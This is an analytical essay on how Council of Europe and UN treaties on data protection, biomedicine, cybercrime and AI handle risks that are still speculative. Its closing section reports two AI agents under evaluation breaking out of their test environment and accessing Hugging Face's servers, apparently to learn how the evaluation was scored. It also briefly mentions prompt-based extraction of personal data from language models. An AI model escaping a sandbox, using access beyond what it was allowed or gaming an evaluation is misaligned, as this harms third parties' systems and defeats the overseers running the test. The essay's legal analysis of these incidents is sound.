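# How human-rights framework treaties handle technologies whose risks are still speculative

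## What these treaties are and when a risk counts as speculative

Human-rights framework treaties are agreements in which states accept general principles for protecting people and leave the detail to later instruments or to national law. Since 1981 the Council of Europe has used such treaties, or something close to them, to set rules for technologies whose worst effects nobody had yet seen. The Council, founded in 1949, is an organisation of 46 European states that includes all 27 EU countries but is separate from the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies.

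Four of the Council of Europe's later treaties each deal with a new technology. Convention 108, named after its number in the Council's treaty series, opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and protects individuals when computers process information about them. In 2018 the Council adopted a protocol amending it, and the modernised text is called Convention 108+. The biomedicine convention (Oviedo, 4 April 1997) covers medicine and biology as applied to human beings. The Cybercrime Convention (Budapest, 23 November 2001) covers crimes committed against or with computers. The AI convention (Vilnius, 5 September 2024) covers the design, building, use and retirement of artificial intelligence systems.

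### Framework conventions in name and in practice

Only the AI convention has the word "framework" in its title. According to the treaty's official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the Committee of Ministers, through which member governments take the Council's decisions, had asked for a binding instrument with "general common principles". The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. The drafters wanted states to apply their existing human-rights obligations to the whole life of an AI system. They did not aim to regulate AI technologies as such or to create new human rights.

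The biomedicine convention started out as a framework convention, and it kept that design even though the word "framework" was dropped from its title. In 1991 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, proposed a main text of general principles with additional protocols on specific aspects. An additional protocol is a separate treaty attached to a convention, and it binds only the states that accept it. The Committee of Ministers then commissioned a convention with this structure and named organ transplants and research on human beings as the first subjects for protocols. According to the Council's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), the finished treaty contains only the most important principles and leaves more detailed questions to the protocols.

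Convention 108 works much like a framework convention, although nobody commissioned it as one. Its central chapter sets out a "common core" of principles, as the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) calls them. Each state chooses how to put these principles into its own law, and a committee of the parties helps bring the national versions closer together.

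Unlike the data protection, biomedicine and AI treaties, which restrain the people who use a technology, the Cybercrime Convention is a criminal-law treaty that equips states to pursue offenders. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) gives its aims as harmonising national definitions of offences, giving investigators the powers they need for electronic evidence, and setting up fast co-operation between states. Article 15 limits those powers by obliging states to provide conditions and safeguards that adequately protect human rights.

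### How a treaty comes to bind

The Committee of Ministers must approve any plan for a new treaty before drafting begins, and since 1998 it has consulted the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe on every draft. A committee of experts negotiates the text. When the Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty, the text becomes final but does not yet bind any state. The Council of Europe's *About Treaties* states that the conventions "are not statutory acts of the Organisation"; they owe their legal existence to the states that sign and ratify them.

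Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state that has signed a treaty, called a signatory, must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The duty to carry out the treaty depends on ratification, the formal consent to be bound, which in many countries needs a vote in parliament and can take years. The United States signed the Cybercrime Convention on the day it opened, in November 2001. The State Department did not recommend that the President send it to the Senate for approval until September 2003, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 108-11* (2003). States outside the Council can usually join as well, by accession, if the Committee of Ministers invites them.

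The last step is entry into force, which happens once enough ratifications have come in. Thomas Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* gives the threshold for the AI convention as five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and a single ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three required member ratifications were still missing. The Council's overview page for the treaty lists the EU as a party. Strictly, though, a party is a state or organisation for which the treaty is in force, and by that definition the convention did not yet have any.

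Much of what outsiders know about the drafters' intentions comes from explanatory reports, which the Council of Europe has published with most of its treaties since 1965. The expert committee that drafts a treaty normally prepares its report too. The reports of 1981, 1997, 2001 and 2024 all begin by stating that they may help readers understand or apply the treaty but are not authoritative interpretations of it. The *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018), however, states that it forms part of the context in which to read the treaty's terms, because the Committee of Ministers endorsed it.

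The AI convention's drafters wrote in the commentary that they wanted the treaty to be "future proof" and to cover risks that do not yet exist. The corresponding words in the treaty are "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". A government can read those words narrowly and disagree with the commentary without breaking any obligation, though others may quote the commentary against it.

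### Known harm, measurable risk and speculative risk

A known harm has already happened. The Cybercrime Convention's drafters, for example, cited the computer viruses that had recently spread around the world to explain why the consequences of crime could now reach further. They could define offences based on what people had already done with computers.

A risk is measurable when the harm has happened often enough in similar cases for someone to estimate the odds. For example, the biomedicine convention requires that patients be told the risks of a medical intervention before they consent to it. The Council of Europe adds that these include both the risks of that type of intervention and those that come from the patient's own age or other illnesses. A surgeon can usually meet this duty, at least roughly, because other patients have had the operation before.

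A speculative risk is a possible harm that has not yet occurred and whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence. A newly built bridge has never collapsed, but its collapse is not a speculative risk, because engineers can work out how likely it is from what they know about steel and load. The same biomedicine treaty addressed a risk that was speculative. Its drafters observed that science was finding more and more ways to act on the human genome, and wrote that the danger might now extend beyond the individual and society to "the human species itself". When they finished in 1996, nobody could point to an instance of such harm or say how likely it was.

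"Speculative" describes the evidence for a risk, not how large the danger is or whether it is real. A speculative risk becomes a known harm the first time it happens.

The dangers of a single technology can range from well understood to unforeseeable. The AI convention's drafters listed discrimination, the undermining of democratic processes and the use of AI by some states for repression. They added that AI would bring challenges to human rights "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting". Unlike the worry about the genome, these challenges could not be named. Drafters can write a specific ban against a danger they can name, even if they cannot say how likely it is, but for one they cannot name, they have to write something broader or arrange for someone to write the rule later.

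Article 1 of the AI convention also requires states to grade their measures according to the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts. This rule fits measurable risks better than speculative ones, whose severity may be enormous while their probability is unknown. The Council of Europe leaves each state to decide how to balance the competing interests, so one government could in good faith do far more than another about the same uncertain danger.

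### Rights without an identifiable victim

Human-rights law usually starts from a person who complains that the state has interfered with a right. A court then asks whether the interference had a legal basis and was necessary and proportionate. Convention 108 follows this pattern in its vocabulary. It protects information about an identified or identifiable individual, the "data subject", a term that expresses the idea that this person has a right over the information even when others have gathered it. The remedies in the AI convention also start from a person whose rights have been interfered with, since states must make them available for violations of human rights, so a violation must have taken place.

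A speculative risk may have no identifiable victim. The people it might harm are unknown, some may not yet have been born, and no one has yet interfered with their rights. The people a restriction affects are easy to identify, such as the researcher who may not run an experiment or the company that may not release a product. They have rights too, and the restriction affects them today. Convention 108's drafters accepted limits on the free flow of information only where these were "strictly justified" by the protection of other individual rights. Restrictions based on a speculative risk have trouble meeting that test, because there is no particular individual whose rights they protect.

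The biomedicine convention is the most ambitious attempt to protect more than the individual. Its drafters wrote that they were acting at the level of the individual, society and the species, and its preamble refers to humanity and future generations. But Article 2 puts the interests of the human being above the sole interest of society or science, and the drafters wanted every other article read in that light. They also could not agree on who counts as "everyone", the word the treaty uses for the holders of its rights, so they left the definition to national law.

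Large-scale harm is still a human-rights matter, since an event that killed a great many people would plainly engage the right to life. The difficulty lies in when the harm would occur and whom it would affect. This matters for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the danger that the most capable general-purpose models could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The AI convention creates no new human right to be free from such a danger, so any argument that the treaty covers it has to rely on existing rights. The drafters did loosen the usual starting point in Article 3, which requires only that an activity have the "potential to interfere" with what the treaty protects, so a state need not wait for a victim before it acts. The article does not specify how much potential is enough when nobody can quantify it.

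### Too early or too late

Drafters who face a speculative risk also have to decide when to write a rule. If they write it early, they have to guess where the harm will come from, and they may guess wrong. If they wait, they have better evidence, but by then governments and companies have built their practices around the technology, and the rule has to fit those practices. Students of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

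Convention 108's drafters had in mind the large files of the period, such as payroll, social security and medical records. They correctly expected computing to grow as costs fell and new telecommunication links opened, but their account of who can be identified from data became outdated. The 1981 commentary covered people who could be easily identified, and left out identification "by means of very sophisticated methods". By 2018, methods that would have seemed exotic in 1981 had become ordinary, and the Council of Europe was treating people as identifiable if an IP address, a device or a combination of data was enough to single them out.

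In other ways the same treaty was late, since by 1981 seven member states already had general data protection laws, and banks, travel firms and credit-card companies were routinely processing data across borders. The drafters could borrow principles that national legislatures had already adopted, but they were also limited by having to write for governments with laws of their own to protect. The AI convention's drafters made a similar concession by requiring states, in many articles, to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe confirms that existing legislation may meet this requirement as well as new legislation, so a state with suitable laws might join without changing any of them.

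Drafters can also postpone the choice, as the experts behind Convention 108 did on the question of which country's law applies when the data, the computer and the person are in different places. They decided that specific rules would be "premature" and agreed to keep the matter under review and deal with it in a later protocol if necessary. The additional protocol that followed covered supervisory authorities and transborder data flows instead. By waiting, the drafters avoided a bad guess, but no state was obliged to return to the question.

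The drafters of the four treaties found several other ways to write rules under uncertainty. They stated general principles without naming any technique, defined offences by conduct, banned a use of genetics before anyone could carry it out safely, and obliged states to assess and manage risks as they appear. They also limited states' obligations by excluding whole activities and by allowing reservations, which let a state join without accepting a particular provision. Finally, they set up procedures for changing the rules later.

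## General principles in technology-neutral words: the data protection treaties

Convention 108 is the oldest of the four treaties and relies the most on general principles. Its wording is technology-neutral, meaning that its rules address conduct and effects without naming a technique. Forty-five years later, a committee of the treaty's parties is applying the same principles to language models.

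### Rules for the data banks of 1973

In 1968 the Parliamentary Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers whether the European Convention on Human Rights and national laws protected privacy well enough against modern technology. Experts studied the question over the next two years and concluded that they did not. National laws covered only particular areas, such as letters, telecommunications and the home. The experts also doubted that the Convention's right to private life would help, because they took it to cover interference only by public authorities, not by private firms.

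A new committee began considering computers in 1972. The Council of Europe's *Draft resolution on the protection of the privacy of individuals* (1973), which includes the committee's draft commentary, indicates how small the field was. Electronic data banks played "a minor role" in the smaller, less industrialised states, and very few member states had a data privacy law. A magnetic disk held 100 million characters. The major British banks kept about 25,000 million characters on disk for overnight processing, roughly 25 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick today.

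The harms were mostly predictions. The experts described growing public worry about possible misuse, and inferred the other harms from what computers could do and how their owners were likely to behave. They thought a firm that had paid to store data might look for new ways to use it to recover the cost. They also warned that computer records could look more reliable than they were.

The experts preferred a recommendation to a treaty at that stage partly because computing was changing rapidly. They also expected governments to carry out the rules differently, some by licensing data banks and others by keeping a public register, and so thought it prudent "only to formulate general principles". The general wording allowed for these differences as well as for changes in technology, so the experts would have needed it even if they had known exactly how computers would develop.

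The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted ten principles for companies in *Resolution (73) 22 on the protection of the privacy of individuals* (1973) and eight for public bodies in *Resolution (74) 29 on the protection of the privacy of individuals* (1974). Neither resolution was binding. The 1974 resolution recommended that governments keep the public informed about new data banks, but it let an authority use sensitive data for a new purpose by amending the data bank's own rules.

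For the binding treaty, the experts considered a reciprocity model, in which each country would refuse to process data about another country's residents in ways that the other country's law prohibited. They preferred principles common to all parties, because reciprocity would have made people's rights depend on where they lived. Negotiations began in November 1976, and a second committee finished the text in 1980. Observers came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and from four of its non-European members, including the United States. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Data processing and the protection of human rights* (1980) welcomed the progress and stated that effective legislation should keep pace with technological development.

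The resolutions had regulated "electronic data banks", but the Council of Europe explained that by 1981 "data bank" had come to mean a pool of data open to several users. The drafters therefore replaced the term with "automated data file".

### Principles that need no forecast

Article 5 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* contains the core rules. An organisation must obtain and process personal data fairly and lawfully. It must store them for specified and legitimate purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The data must be accurate, and must be relevant and not excessive for the purpose. The organisation may keep them in identifiable form for no longer than the purpose requires.

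Applying these rules does not require predicting what computers will do. Purpose limitation, for example, means that an organisation may use data only in ways compatible with its reason for storing them. A clinic that keeps records to treat patients breaks the rule if it sells them to an insurer, whether it sends them on punched cards or over the internet. The drafters did not list the permissible purposes, and the experts of 1973 had thought such a list inappropriate for an international text, but the drafters did rule out storing data for undefined purposes.

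The experts of 1973 also wanted to stop the "unbridled hoarding of data". A fixed cap on volume that suited a disk of 100 million characters would soon have looked absurd. The treaty instead measures excess against the purpose, so the limit needs no revision as storage grows. The Council of Europe explains that security measures should likewise follow the current state of the art, so the duty grows as methods improve.

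Article 6, on special categories of data, comes closest to a prediction. The drafters thought the risk of processing usually depends on the context rather than the content of the data. They made an exception for data revealing racial origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and for data about health, sexual life and criminal convictions. A state may not allow computers to process these unless its law provides appropriate safeguards. The drafters chose categories that every member state already considered sensitive, so the list came from shared experience of discrimination and prejudice that long predated computers. States may add other categories, such as trade-union membership, which only some countries considered sensitive.

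All these rules are addressed to states. The drafters did not design the treaty to be self-executing, so nobody can claim a right against a company under the treaty alone.

### What the 1981 wording missed

The wording was neutral about machines, but it assumed that data would be kept in a file, held by a known organisation, and that the people described could go and ask to see it. In 1973 the experts had considered requiring data banks to tell people what they held about them, but decided against it because they feared that printouts would go astray in the post and that the burden would hamper data processing. They expected individuals to make their own enquiries, which is reasonable when the data bank belongs to an employer or a credit bureau. On the web, any number of strangers can copy a page, and the person it describes does not know whom to ask.

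The rules on sending data abroad had a similar weakness. The drafters covered every medium they could think of, from punched tape to packet-switched networks, but they assumed that each transfer had a sender and a recipient. Someone who publishes a web page makes it available in every country at once, without choosing a recipient.

The experts did foresee the danger of inference. They wrote in 1973 that data "by themselves inoffensive" might be correlated until they became a threat, but no principle followed from this remark. A regulator might stretch Article 6, which covers data "revealing" a person's beliefs, to shopping records from which a company infers someone's religion. But the official commentary extends "revealing" only to activities that result from the beliefs. The treaty also has no specific rule on profiling, which means combining data about a person to predict what they are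 like or what they will do.

Convention 108 also has no provision on automated decisions. The drafters noted that many decisions affecting people drew on computer files, but they wrote nothing about decisions that the computer itself makes. They had a model available, because France, which took part in the negotiations, had already restricted decisions based solely on an automated profile in its 1978 data protection act.

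### What Convention 108+ added

The amending protocol of 2018 kept the 1981 principles and added new duties. By June 2026 it had 34 ratifications and was not yet in force, according to the Council of Europe's *50th Plenary Meeting Abridged Report* (2026). The modernised text no longer depends on the concept of a file, and it counts collection as processing. It requires an organisation to have the person's consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law, and to tell people what it is doing with their data. It also adds genetic data and biometric data that identify a person to the special categories.

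Article 10 requires an organisation to examine the likely impact on people's rights before it starts processing, and to design the processing to prevent or minimise the risk. The drafters in 1981 tried to write rules that needed no forecast, but in 2018 they required each organisation to make its own forecast for each new use, because it knows its technology better than a treaty drafter could. However, the organisation also has an interest in finding that the risk is small.

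Article 9 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless someone takes their views into account. National law may authorise exceptions if it protects the person in other ways. People may also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them. Because the first right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer can avoid it by having a member of staff approve whatever the computer recommends.

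An organisation must notify the supervisory authority without delay of data breaches that may seriously interfere with people's rights. Without this duty, a company can keep a leak secret, and regulators may continue to treat a harm as speculative after it has happened several times.

### Training a language model on scraped data

Suppose a company copies billions of public web pages to train a chatbot. One page contains a forum post in which a woman describes, under her own name, her treatment for depression. The company never contacts her.

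Under the 1981 text, the post is personal data because it relates to an identified person. If she had used a pseudonym, the company could have relied on the 1981 exclusion of "very sophisticated methods" of identification. In the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), a committee of the parties cites research on language models unmasking online accounts on a large scale, which weakens that argument. Copying the page is not "processing" in the 1981 sense, but the company must still obtain the data fairly and lawfully. Storing the post and running calculations on it during training clearly are processing.

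National law determines whether it is fair to take a post that she wrote for other patients. Purpose limitation is harder to apply. A chatbot that can do almost anything has only a loosely defined purpose, and a regulator could treat that as the kind of undefined purpose that the drafters ruled out. If the regulator accepts the purpose, the rule against excessive data excludes little, because hardly any text is irrelevant to a general-purpose chatbot.

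Accuracy raises a different problem, because a model trained on correct data can still produce false statements. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for years found in August 2024 that Microsoft's Bing Copilot linked him to the crimes he had covered, because his name had appeared near them so often. The accuracy rule applies to such a statement only if the regulator treats the chatbot's output as personal data in its own right. The Council of Europe committee considers that such output can be personal data.

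The limit on storage fits even less well. In 1973 the experts assumed that a computer could erase information automatically on a set date. What a model learns in training is spread across billions of numerical settings, so an engineer cannot simply find the woman's entry and delete it.

Article 6 is the strictest rule for the company. The post concerns the woman's health, and the article has no exception for information that people have published themselves. Read literally, it requires a state to have appropriate safeguards in law before anyone trains a model on such posts. The woman could also demand access to her data and have it corrected under the national law that implements the treaty, but she would first have to suspect that the company had it.

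Under the 2018 text, the company has to meet every principle from the moment it copies the page, and it needs a legal basis. Public availability "does not automatically create a legal basis", according to the committee's draft of August 2026, as quoted by PPC Land. The company would probably claim a legitimate interest, and would have to show that this interest is lawful and that the processing is necessary and proportionate to its effect on the people concerned. It would also have to inform the woman. The treaty excuses an organisation that got the data elsewhere if informing people is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and a company with billions of pages will certainly claim disproportionate effort.

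The company would also have to examine the likely impact before copying anything. It could not claim that the risk is unknown, because researchers have already measured how models memorise their training text. PPC Land reports that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, one model reproduced it about 1,000 times more often than a sequence that appeared once. The company could respond by removing duplicates or leaving out health forums. The committee adds that an examination may lead to the conclusion that the processing should not start at all.

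The right concerning automated decisions does not apply to the training, but it would apply if an employer later let the chatbot reject the woman's job application without considering her views. If an outsider extracted her personal details from the model with carefully chosen prompts, the company would probably have to report a breach, although its lawyers might argue that the chatbot had merely answered a question. In one such attack, researchers extracted personal information, such as email signatures, for about $200 worth of computing.

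### The committee's drafts on language models

At its June 2025 plenary, the Council of Europe committee that oversees Convention 108 endorsed an expert report, *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), and decided to write guidelines on the subject. It asked delegations for comments in November 2025 and again in June 2026. The August 2026 draft was meant for further discussion at the plenary scheduled for 18 to 20 November. In June 2026 the committee was also preparing guidelines on neuroscience under the same treaty.

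The committee's May 2026 draft guidelines are meant to explain the existing treaty and would create no new rights or obligations. In them, the committee calls Convention 108+ "technologically neutral" and applies it article by article. It insists on distinguishing a model from the system built around it, because memory features, connected tools and access permissions create risks that nobody can detect by examining the model alone.

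The committee also stretches the wording in places. Article 10 refers to examining the impact before processing begins, but the committee reads it as requiring continuous assessment for as long as the system exists, because companies keep changing these systems after release. Its August draft turned general duties into quite specific advice on AI agents, which can act by themselves. It advises that an agent's permission to read data should be separate from its permission to change or delete them, and that a person with real authority to stop the agent should review any action with irreversible effects. The committee also warned that the reasoning a model writes out is not a reliable record of how it reached a decision, so a company cannot simply give this text to someone who asks for the reasons.

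### Who makes the hard decisions

The main criticism of general principles is that the drafters avoided wrong guesses by leaving the difficult questions to national legislators and regulators, who may disagree. For example, neither the 1981 nor the 2018 text settles whether a company may train a model on a patient's forum post, which is the question that matters to both the company and the patient. The 1981 text did not even require states to have a data protection authority, only to designate a body for co-operation with other countries.

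The principles can also conflict. A larger and more varied dataset may make a model less biased, but the rule against excessive data favours a smaller one. In its May draft, the committee lists this and other conflicts and asks organisations to document how they resolve them. It also wrote that there were "serious questions" about whether organisations could uphold the treaty's principles without additional technical and organisational measures. The problem is worse because the committee decided to write guidelines two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, when companies had already trained several generations of models.

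Defenders can reply that someone had to make these decisions, and that the drafters of 1981 were badly placed to do so. Their detailed rules would have dealt with disks and data banks, while a regulator in 2026 can look at the actual system. General principles also apply to a new technology from its first day, so no parliament had to pass a law about chatbots before a regulator could question the use of health data to train one. The results may differ less between countries than critics fear. The Council of Europe describes Convention 108 as the foundation for data protection law in over 40 European countries, and in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a three-condition test of legitimate interest for scraping.

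The reply is convincing for harms that a regulator can notice and correct, provided that the regulator has the staff and legal power to act. A company can correct a false record and pay compensation for a leak, and later decisions can draw on what went wrong. The reply is much less convincing where the damage is hard to reverse. A regulator who decides in 2026 that a company should not have trained a model on certain posts in 2022 cannot easily remove them from the model. For a harm that might happen only once, on a very large scale, there would be no earlier cases to learn from. The duty to examine impact in advance is the only part of Convention 108+ that requires a decision before the harm occurs, and the organisation that wants to go ahead makes that decision.

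## Offences defined by conduct: the cybercrime treaties

Convention 108 lets regulators decide what "fairly" means in each case. Criminal law can leave less open to interpretation, because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. The Cybercrime Convention was also meant to outlast the computers of its time. It defines nine offences by what a person does with a computer or its data, regardless of technique.

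### What the drafters knew and what they expected

In 1989 the Council of Europe recommended that its members criminalise certain computer abuses, and in 1995 it added advice on investigating them, but neither recommendation was binding. In November 1996 the committee that steers the Council's criminal-law work concluded that only a binding treaty would be effective against cross-border crimes. Experts began negotiating in April 1997 and were supposed to finish by the end of 1999, but they needed another year. From April 2000 they released successive drafts so that governments could consult outsiders, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in November 2001.

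Most of the offences came from the 1989 guidelines and addressed known harms, but the drafters thought that a hacker who merely broke into a system might be encouraged to go on to fraud or forgery. The Council of Europe also records a fear that criminals' demand for hacking tools would create "a kind of black market".

Article 9 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, on child pornography, covers realistic computer-generated images that involve no real child. The drafters included them because offenders might use such images to draw children into abuse. AI image generators can now produce this material, and the 2001 wording already covers it, except in states that have opted out of that part.

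The drafters left out several subjects. They considered making it a crime to register a company's name as a web address in order to sell it back, but decided that this was a trademark matter. They could not agree on requiring service providers to keep records of all traffic, or on banning racist propaganda, which some delegations thought would violate freedom of expression. They left the propaganda question for a possible protocol.

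### The parts of an offence

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) collects the treaty and its later documents. Articles 2 to 6 of the treaty protect computers and data against attack. Illegal access is entering all or any part of a computer system, and illegal interception is capturing data in a non-public transmission by technical means. Data interference covers damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data, and system interference covers seriously hindering a computer from working by such means. Article 6 deals with the tools for these crimes.

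A person commits one of these offences only by acting "without right". A security tester hired by a bank to break into its network does the same things as a thief, but commits no offence because the bank has given permission. Opening a public website is not illegal access either, even if a program does it automatically, because anyone who puts up a public site is taken to agree to visits.

The person must also act intentionally, so someone who accidentally spills coffee on a server and damages its data has not committed data interference. The drafters left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and countries differ on how much a person must have foreseen or wanted.

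States may narrow some of the offences. Critics of a broad hacking offence pointed out that some intrusions do no harm and that others have exposed security weaknesses. Article 2 therefore lets a state limit the offence to cases where, for example, the intruder got past security measures or had a dishonest aim. For system interference, each state decides how serious the hindering must be. The drafters considered a flood of messages serious if it significantly impaired the owner's use of the system. They set no numerical threshold, just as Convention 108 sets none for excessive data.

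### Tools with two uses

Article 6 is the most preventive of the five articles. It criminalises producing, selling, importing or distributing a tool for committing the offences in the other four, even if nobody has used the tool yet. The drafters had a precedent in the 1929 convention against counterfeiting currency, which also criminalised preparing to commit the crime.

A program that searches a network for weaknesses is useful to both the network's owner and an intruder. The drafters debated at length which tools to cover. If the article covered only tools made exclusively for crime, prosecutors would find it almost impossible to prove that a tool qualified, and the article would hardly ever apply. If it covered every tool that could serve a crime, the maker of a lawful product could become a criminal purely because of an alleged state of mind. The drafters compromised on devices "designed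 or adapted primarily" for committing the offences.

A prosecutor must also prove that the person intended someone to use the tool for one of those crimes. Article 6 explicitly protects tools for authorised testing. Passwords and access codes face stricter rules. They need not have been designed for crime, and a state that opts out of the rest of the article must still ban selling or distributing them.

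The compromise works reasonably well for a program with one main function. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model that can both repair software and attack it. The model's developer did not design it primarily for crime, so releasing it, even carelessly, would not normally fall under Article 6, however dangerous it was. Someone who retrained the model specifically to break into computers might have "adapted" it, and would commit the offence if they had the required intent. The drafters wanted to keep honest toolmakers out of prison, and did not limit how dangerous a lawful tool may be.

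### Powers and safeguards

Under the convention, investigators must be able to order a company to preserve specified data for up to 90 days, to demand or seize data, and to intercept communications in serious cases. These powers extend beyond the nine offences to any crime for which there is electronic evidence, such as a murder where a phone holds evidence.

Article 15 requires safeguards for these powers that respect proportionality and protect rights, including those in the human-rights treaties the state has joined. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include supervision by a judge or another independent body, stated grounds for using a power, and limits on its scope and duration. The Council of Europe explains that intercepting someone's messages calls for stricter conditions than ordering a company not to delete a file.

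The drafters did not specify safeguards for each power, because the parties would have very different legal systems. Protection therefore depends heavily on the state. The words "as appropriate" let a government argue that a power does not need a judge's approval. A state that has joined few human-rights treaties also has fewer international obligations for Article 15 to refer to. The European Court of Human Rights can review interception in France, but it has no jurisdiction over parties outside Europe such as Brazil or Nigeria.

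### Guidance notes and protocols

A committee of the parties adopts guidance notes on how the treaty applies to particular subjects. According to the Council of Europe, the note on the term "computer system" states a "common understanding" that the parties reached at the committee's first meeting, in 2006. By August 2025 the committee had adopted 14 notes, on subjects including botnets, ransomware, phishing, terrorism and election interference.

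A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over. The treaty does not mention botnets, but it covers the steps involved. The attacker enters other people's machines, which is illegal access, and installs software on them, which alters their data. Using the network to overwhelm a website is system interference. Someone who sells the controlling software may commit misuse of devices.

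Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, also fits the older wording. Locking the files suppresses data and, in a hospital, may seriously hinder the computers. The demand for money fits less neatly because the treaty has no offence of extortion, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it amounts to computer-related fraud or rely on national law. *On Digital Technologies and Elections*, by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law, similarly applies Articles 2 to 5 to attacks on election computers.

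The notes can apply the treaty only to acts it already describes, because a shared reading of a treaty cannot create a new crime. To add one, the parties need a protocol. The 2003 protocol requires the states that accept it to criminalise racist and xenophobic acts committed through computer systems, a subject on which the original drafters had failed to agree. The 2022 protocol adds faster ways of getting electronic evidence across borders. A paper on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh gives the example of direct disclosure by domain name registrars.

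The central offences, in Articles 2 to 6, have kept their 2001 wording through both protocols, and the committee has not needed new wording to cover techniques that criminals have invented since.

### The UN convention

Russia never joined the Cybercrime Convention and proposed a United Nations treaty as an alternative. In December 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate one. According to Just Security, Russia, China, Iran and India wanted many more offences, including speech that governments regard as promoting extremism, but a coalition of democratic countries largely determined the outcome. At the final session in August 2024, Iran still called votes on deleting several human-rights safeguards. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that it lost them all. The General Assembly adopted the treaty that December.

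The core offences are close to those in the 2001 treaty. In *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, Fidler (2025) calls the two treaties substantively similar but procedurally different. The UN convention adds offences such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. Its rules on evidence are more controversial. States must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison could therefore ask another state for a critic's emails as evidence of a serious crime.

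Article 6 of the convention requires states to carry out the convention consistently with their human-rights obligations, and bars them from interpreting it as permission to suppress freedoms such as expression and assembly. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, supported the suppression clause during the negotiations. It also wanted the article to name specific human-rights treaties, but the final text does not. A state that receives a request for someone's emails may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish a person for political opinions, so a critic is protected only if that state is willing to refuse.

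ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that defends freedom of expression, objected that governments often use cybercrime laws to violate rights in the name of national security. According to the think tank CEPA, more than 40 governments warned that the proposed UN treaty could become a tool of repression at home and abroad, and the US Chamber of Commerce called it "fundamentally flawed". Defenders can reply that Russia did not get the treaty it asked for. Its campaign may even have helped the older Cybercrime Convention, since Brazil and Nigeria joined it during the UN talks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025).

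The UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states signed at once. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications needed. The United States had not signed. The three states that had ratified were Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Qatar's reservation, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, excludes the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images on the grounds that they contradict Islamic law and national values.

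### Plans for more offences

The General Assembly also asked the committee to negotiate a protocol that might add further offences, although the convention is not yet in force. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* calendar, the first session will run from 18 to 29 January 2027 in Vienna. On the same dates, the committee will discuss rules of procedure for future meetings of the parties. It failed to agree on these in January 2026, mainly because states disagreed about how far civil-society groups should take part.

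Some of the proposals would move away from defining crimes by what someone does to a computer. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. It could also make companies that provide advertising, payment or technical services liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and has a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. The catch-all goes against the advice of the drafters of the 2001 convention, who urged states to define offences as clearly as possible.

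Other governments urged restraint. Norway opposed new offences for crimes that computers do not materially change, and the United Kingdom wanted proof of a gap in existing law. The United States called the talks premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

Anjum and Abdalla argue that the convention's neutral wording already covers crimes committed with AI, and that using AI does not in itself make an act a new kind of crime. This is convincing when a person uses AI as a tool, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write the emails, but less convincing when an AI system does something nobody asked it to do.

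### Who intended the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was evaluating as agents had broken out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. If an employee had done this deliberately, it would clearly have been illegal access, because it involved entering part of a computer system without Hugging Face's consent. OpenAI's permission to test its own agents did not extend to another company's servers. The remaining element of the offence is intent.

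The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. A court might accept that as a description of their behaviour, but it could not convict them, because an AI agent is neither a human being nor a company. The convention requires penalties that include prison for human offenders, and otherwise deals only with legal persons such as companies.

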